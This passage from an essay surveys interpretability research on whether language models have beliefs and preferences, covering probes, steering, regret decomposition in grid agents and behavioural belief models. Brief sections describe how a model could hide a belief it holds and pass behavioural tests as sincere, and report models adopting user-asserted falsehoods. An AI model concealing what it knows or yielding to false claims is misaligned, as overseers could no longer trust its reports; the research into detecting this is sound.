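In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block posed a harder case for interpretationists, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation. It would talk like a person without doing any reasoning. Interpretationists can answer that there are too many possible conversations for such a machine to be built, so in practice flexible behaviour is good evidence of a suitable inner organisation. But this reply partly concedes the representationalist's point that the inner organisation matters.

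### Propositional interpretability

Representationalists have to explain what gives an inner state its content. Chalmers takes up this problem as part of what he calls propositional interpretability, the project of identifying an AI system's beliefs, desires, credences and other attitudes to propositions. Finding the concepts in a model is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

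Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. The log could cover only active judgements, which are in a network's activations. Standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, where a probe on activations can't read them.

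Theories of content mostly use two principles. According to the information principle, which probing relies on, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, which steering relies on, a state represents what it leads the system to act on. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore now combine the two. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also do so, since they include both use and accuracy, which is a matter of information.

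Current methods are far from producing a log of a model's thoughts. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples for each proposition or property. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced the need for labels by training one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name belongs with which country. The probes' combined outputs yield propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but most of these features seem to represent concepts rather than propositions, and some may not even represent concepts. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a tendency to flatter without representing the concept of flattery.

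Some philosophers object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers proposes avoiding this dispute by using a broader category of attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. We can use such attitudes to explain and predict behaviour without settling whether any of them are genuine beliefs, which may partly be a question about how we use the word "belief".

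### Whether interpretation needs behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify beliefs from inner representations without studying behaviour in many settings. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating a claim as a basis for action whether or not one believes it. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 10 percent might assume it will rain when planning a wedding, but not when planning a picnic. Their credence is the same in both cases, and only the stakes differ. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when the stakes change, while acceptances can vary with the stakes.

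An acceptance could largely meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. It guides behaviour, occurs in many domains, and has to be fairly consistent with other acceptances. On ordinary facts, it would usually be accurate. Labels of "true" and "false" don't distinguish acceptance from belief, so a probe trained on those labels doesn't either.

Friedman and Duede compare the situation to research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's nervous system using signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces a much narrower signal and that the broad signals were mostly for communication. They then used narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

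Behaviour is harder to avoid in identifying which attitude a state represents than in identifying its content. A belief, a goal and a supposition can all be about the same earthquake, and they differ largely in what they lead the system to do. A stronger argument would be that activations have no content until behaviour supplies it. Contrast-consistent search gives this some support, because it can find a direction without showing which end means "true". But labelled facts can show which end means "true" without any reference to what the model does.

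A representationalist can accept this and still deny that beliefs consist in behaviour. Behaviour may be necessary as evidence, but it is also ambiguous, like the decision to leave the umbrella at home. Steering experiments already connect inner states to behaviour, and researchers could similarly test for acceptance by raising the stakes in a prompt, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the truth score changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probing methods are fine-grained enough to make such distinctions, but they don't reject work on inner mechanisms.

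Friedman and Duede also argue that many practical questions can be answered without appealing to beliefs. For example, earlier work by Duede and others found that hallucinated answers tend to read more like stories than accurate ones do. A user could therefore check story-like answers more carefully, without a truth direction. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a correlation found in one setting may not hold in another. Understanding what causes the correlation inside the model could help predict when it will fail.

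Some philosophers think that human beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs in the same person. This complicates the acceptance test. If they are right, the reversal in the chakras conversation would not by itself show that Gemma had no beliefs about chakras. But fragmented beliefs would still have to respond to evidence, and the scores in the scripted argument, which changed with the speaker, did not seem to.

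### Standards for a preference

Accuracy doesn't apply to preferences as it does to beliefs, as Chalmers's thermostat example shows. In a 60-degree room, a thermostat reading of 70 is wrong, but a setting of 70 isn't an error and simply turns the heating on. No fact about the world makes a preference correct, so the closest equivalent of accuracy is how well a representation predicts choices. Chalmers doubted that probes could easily extend to goals without independent information about the system's goals. Fitted utilities provide such information, and Gilg and colleagues' probes predicted them accurately for new tasks.

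Coherent preferences should not depend on wording or run in cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rare in the largest models they tested. Gambles would be a harder test for a preference vector. If its scores are utilities in the sense of decision theory, and one task scores 2 and another 0, then an even chance of either should score about 1.

Gilg and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on topics left out of their training, which is some evidence of uniformity. A stricter test would be whether a vector fitted to preferences between tasks also predicts preferences between events, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

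The evidence on use is mixed, because steering controlled Gemma's choices but not Qwen's. Friedman and Duede list other signs of desire from the philosophical literature. Someone who wants a thing tends to notice information about it, take pleasure in the prospect of it, and think it good. Pleasure is hard to test in a language model, and thinking something good doesn't separate preference from approval. Attention is more promising, because researchers can measure how much a model draws on information about an option.

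These tests don't show whether a preference combines with beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. Suppose a model prefers writing a poem to filling in a spreadsheet, and a prompt explains that button 1 leads to the poem and button 2 to the spreadsheet. If the preference combines with the model's beliefs, swapping the buttons in the prompt should change which button it chooses but not its score for the poem. Steering at the word "poem" should favour whichever button leads to the poem. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a vector that only marked the next action.

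## From estimated beliefs and values to predicted actions

If researchers have found a model's beliefs and values in its activations, they should be able to combine the two to predict what the model does next. This is a harder test than checking each estimate separately. As the umbrella example showed, a single action fits many combinations of belief and utility, so researchers need independent information about one before they can infer the other from behaviour.

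### Moves on a decoded map

The simplest solution is to assume that the model's preferences match the task's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues made this assumption about gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model moved one cell at a time towards a goal in a grid with walls, and it received the whole grid as text at every step. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells.

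The researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each cell from activations recorded before the model started reasoning. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 39 percent of the cells, and a small nonlinear network about 76 percent. The resulting maps usually put the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but they often missed walls.

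Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers interpret these as sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the grid.

But the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map did, averaging 86.9 percent across the five grid sizes. A map of what the model believes should predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does. Some mistakes will also count as optimal by chance on any inaccurate map, because one or two of the four moves are usually optimal on it. Testing maps with random errors of the same size would show how much of the 57.9 percent is due to chance. The decoded maps did outperform the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions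 for the agent and the goal, but each extra position also lets more moves count as optimal.

The assumption about the model's preferences can also fail. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistakes were moves towards the key. A researcher who assumed that the model's only preference was to reach the goal would have to attribute these moves to false beliefs about the grid.

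### Values inferred from moves

Okcu and colleagues therefore estimated the model's values as well. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring values that would explain an agent's behaviour. Their data came from 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, with 3,194 decisions, on a single 9 × 9 grid where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

A state of this world consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. There are 142 possible states. The researchers trained one probe for each of the three components and multiplied the probes' probabilities. For example, if the probes give a probability of 0.6 to a certain cell, 0.9 to having the key and 0.8 to a locked door, that combination gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. After removing impossible combinations, they rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They treat the resulting probability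 distribution over states as the model's belief.

To estimate values, they averaged the activations recorded in each state $s$ to get a vector $\phi(s)$, and assumed that the state's value is a linear function of it, $g(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. A move is as good as the state it leads to. If move $a$ leads from $s$ to $s_a$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(s_{a'})}}$$

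If the four moves lead to states with values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The fitting procedure looks for the $\theta$ that makes the model's actual moves most probable. As with the utilities fitted to pairwise choices, adding the same number to every value doesn't change the probabilities.

Arghal and colleagues point out two weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning. It depends on an assumed rule for how values lead to actions, and different values can explain the same behaviour equally well. The second problem is severe here because $\theta$ has 8,640 entries and there are at most 142 states to fit. The estimated values can therefore be tested only by how well they predict moves from states left out of the fitting.

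### Dividing regret in two

Given a model's decoded belief and a value function, researchers can calculate how much expected value an action gives up compared with the best one. Suppose the decoded belief assigns probability 0.7 to state 1 and 0.3 to state 2. Action A is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action B is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. A's expected value is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, so if the model chooses B, it gives up 0.4.

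Someone who knew the state would always get 1. Action B has an expected value of only 0.3, so its expected regret is 0.7. The model could have avoided 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of this regret without knowing the state by choosing A, which has an expected value of 0.7. Okcu and colleagues call this avoidable part the belief-action gap. The other 0.3 is the value of perfect information, which is the expected regret that remains even with the best action under uncertainty. If the model had chosen A, its gap would have been 0.

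In general, if $E$ is the average over states weighted by the decoded belief and $a$ is the action taken,

$$\text{gap} = \max_{a'} E[g(s_{a'})] - E[g(s_a)]$$

$$\text{value of information} = E\left[\max_{a'} g(s_{a'})\right] - \max_{a'} E[g(s_{a'})]$$

Adding the two cancels the middle term and gives the total regret.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when it had to answer immediately. They fitted separate probes and values for each condition. The table also shows results for states that were not in the probes' training data.

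| Average | All decisions: before | After | New states: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Uncertainty of decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the gap was smaller, but the decoded belief was less certain and less accurate. In new states, the position probe's best guess was within one step of the true position 95.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 percent after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without improving the beliefs, and that some failures come from how a model turns information into action.

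### Unused beliefs or poor estimates

The results could also come from the estimates. A blurred belief can shrink the gap even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In the two-state example, suppose the model chooses B every time and only the decoded belief changes:

| Decoded belief | Gap | Value of information | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
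| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the belief becomes less certain, the gap and the total regret fall and the value of information rises, as they did in the experiment. Reasoning presumably also improved the model's moves, but the averages don't separate the two effects. The researchers know the true state, so they could separate the effects by calculating regret at that state in both conditions.

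A model can also have a positive gap without ignoring a belief, because the formula for $P(a \mid s)$ assumes some randomness. Even an agent that followed the formula exactly would sometimes choose a lower-valued move. With two moves whose values differ by 1, it would choose the worse one 27 percent of the time and have an average gap of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.268 measured after reasoning. With four moves, the average could be higher. It is therefore more useful to compare the measured gap with the gap the fitted formula predicts than with zero.

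The value estimates are the weakest part of the method. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and always guessing the most common move would do better than that before reasoning, because the model chose some moves much more often than others. In Arghal and colleagues' grids with a key and a door, the same model made an optimal move 98.7 percent of the time. Assuming that it would move towards the goal would probably have predicted its moves much better than the fitted values did.

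The activations seem to contain the information needed to choose well. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the model's own moves and predicted 45.4 percent of them. When they kept the same activations but used a planning program's moves instead, accuracy rose to 96.0 percent. They take this as evidence that the activations represent the right order of moves more clearly than the model's behaviour does. However, a planner's moves are also easier to predict because they follow a fixed rule, while the model's moves contain sampling noise.

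Stronger evidence for unused information comes from games in which the prompt states the payoffs, so researchers don't have to infer the values. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. In one type of game, the model and an opponent repeatedly chose between two actions, and the model had to infer the opponent's habits from earlier rounds. The other games were a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. Linear probes usually predicted the hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did. The researchers calculated that choosing the best action for the decoded beliefs would have increased payoffs in about 95 percent of games.

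A badly inaccurate probe could hardly produce such an improvement, so these failures don't come from missing information. It is less clear whether the model held the information as a belief. A linear predictor given only the facts in the prompt estimated the opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, which suggests that the probe's estimates could largely be a count of the opponent's past moves. The same kind of predictor was near chance on two harder quantities, so the model must have computed part of the answer for those.

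The models may also have failed at a later step. To use a belief in these games, a model has to multiply probabilities by payoffs and compare the totals, which the researchers' calculation does perfectly. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' actions followed them more closely, but the payoffs didn't consistently improve. The models also favoured particular action letters. In one of the paper's sample prompts, action B pays 9.6 or 7.9 and action A pays only 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Mistakes in games like this can't come from failing to use beliefs about the opponent, so their frequency would show how much of the problem has other causes.

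### Changing the reasoning and the activations

To see when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. On average, it changed its preferred move six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At some of these points, they also asked whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes happened when any of the six answers switched between right and wrong.

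So changes in the model's choice of move rarely came from changes in its beliefs about these facts. But the six questions didn't cover the route to the goal. A model with correct beliefs about the nearby walls can still change its belief about which corridor is shorter.

The text of the reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched. Even at probabilities of 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases. This shows that the model relies on what it has written, but the added sentence named a move and gave no new fact about the grid. A false claim that a wall blocked the way would better test whether changing a belief changes the action.

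Changes to activations had much less effect. A nonlinear probe on the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict how decided the model was. But adding a vector for a particular move at these tokens produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same length. Replacing all of one layer's activations at these tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. Arghal and colleagues had similar trouble and could change the model's moves only by replacing activations at every layer at once.

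These failures are weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The grid and the earlier reasoning stay in the prompt, and later layers can read them again through attention. Okcu and colleagues also had no vector known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their method could steer it.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Another approach, close to interpretationism, infers a model's beliefs from what it says and does, without using its activations. Wilder, a computer scientist, argues in a blog post that strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, so an observer has to specify in advance how a belief should affect a reasonable agent's choices.

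Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

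For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate conversations. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 asked for decisions, most with an explicit rule. In one, for example, they told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, they offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In a third, they said that missing a case was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three have a threshold of 20 percent, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

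Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision, the probability $P$ of acting as if the event were true follows

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for that prompt and $\beta$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. With $\beta$ = 3 and $\alpha$ = 4.16, the model is undecided at $z$ = 0.2, which is correct for the bet. It accepts with probability 0.83 if $z$ is 0.3, and 0.08 if $z$ is 0.1.

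The researchers fitted these constants on some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance) and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a general index of model capability. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which is far stronger than gpt-oss-20b.

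For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate on a type of decision, or a whole domain, that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden number made no noticeable difference. For the best models, the answer to "what is the probability?" alone achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This last result weakens one of the original reasons for looking inside models, at least in settings that give a model no incentive to mislead.

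Weaker models also had a $z$ that influenced their decisions, but they didn't apply the stated rules consistently. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent screening decision. These differences were mostly absent in the strongest models. An unexpected choice by a weaker model may therefore reflect a different threshold rather than a different belief. The belief-action gap doesn't distinguish a different threshold from a failure to use the belief.

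Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that $z$ captures something about the particular run, and not only how risky the case looks to any competent reader. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked further questions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the question. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. However, the later answers could simply be repeating a conclusion written in the reasoning.

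### What each method can detect

Like truth probes trained on factual labels, state probes are poor at finding false beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's method avoids this problem because it doesn't use the true answers to infer $z$. If a model bets that a player called Jamie is the werewolf and votes to eliminate Jamie, $z$ is high whether or not Jamie is the werewolf. The method also works on models whose weights are secret. Because it infers $z$ from choices, it can't mistake unused information for a belief.

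For the same reason, it misses information that a model has but doesn't show. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an observer can learn without seeing activations or knowing an agent's utilities. It considers a broad class of agents that usually choose what they expect to be best. If such an agent reports its belief truthfully, its choices must contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the report. As the reported probability of an event rises, its choices must also shift towards actions that are better if the event happens.

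The first condition can detect when an agent has information that it doesn't report. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses 50 of the patients as ill. If 25 of those 50 are ill and 5 of the others are, the model must have had information that it left out of its reports.

Yamin and colleagues tested four model configurations on four medical datasets. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the first condition, mostly narrowly. Predicting the patient's condition from both the model's decision and its reported probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error by 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6 percent for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1. For the second condition, choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one.

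They also prove that if both conditions hold, some agent of this kind with exactly the reported beliefs would produce the same data. Unless the observer knows something about the agent's utilities, reports and choices in a single decision task can therefore show only that the agent could hold the beliefs it reports. A model that recognised Jamie as the werewolf but answered all 16 questions as if Jamie were innocent would seem to sincerely believe that Jamie was innocent. A probe might reveal the deception, if it still worked while the model was deceiving someone.

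Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training a probe to predict $z$ instead of the truth, much as Gilg and colleagues trained one to predict fitted utilities, and then steering along the probe's direction. If that direction represents the belief, steering should change the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions together, by the amounts that a change in $z$ predicts.

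### Two answers competing during generation

A single number for each case can't show how a model arrives at its answer. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) measured which of two competing answers was stronger while a model was reasoning. In one example, the prompt says that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital of France. The model reasons freely before it gives a final answer.

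The researchers copy an activation from the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation counts as containing Paris. They repeat this across many tokens and layers. An answer's dominance is the share of activations that contain it. For example, if 30 percent of the activations contain Paris and 50 percent contain New York, the difference is −0.2, in favour of New York. These are the median differences for factual questions, where positive numbers favour the true answer:

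| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer without asserting it | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Attributes the false answer to a Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes it to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Asserts it and says to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

An assertion had much more effect than a mere mention, and a reliable source had more effect than an unreliable one, as expected of a belief. The difference also predicted the final answer, since it was usually positive when the model gave the true answer and negative when it gave the false one. But when the prompt told Llama to trust the user, it gave the false answer even when that answer was less dominant than usual. An instruction can apparently change both how much support an answer has and how much it needs before the model gives it, which is similar to the thresholds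 in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the losing answer by adding, at every tenth step, an activation that contained it. The final scores of the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Because a shift of any size counted as a success, these figures don't show how often the final answer changed.

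Finding a concept such as New York in a model's activations doesn't mean finding the proposition that New York is the capital of France, as in Chalmers's "Kill humans" example. A model that writes "the user says New York, but New York is not the capital" will also have activations that contain New York. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model that is about to answer "New York" probably also writes the name more often. The researchers leave a comparison with the generated text to future work. If counting how often each name appears in the reasoning predicted the final answer equally well, the activations would add little to the text.
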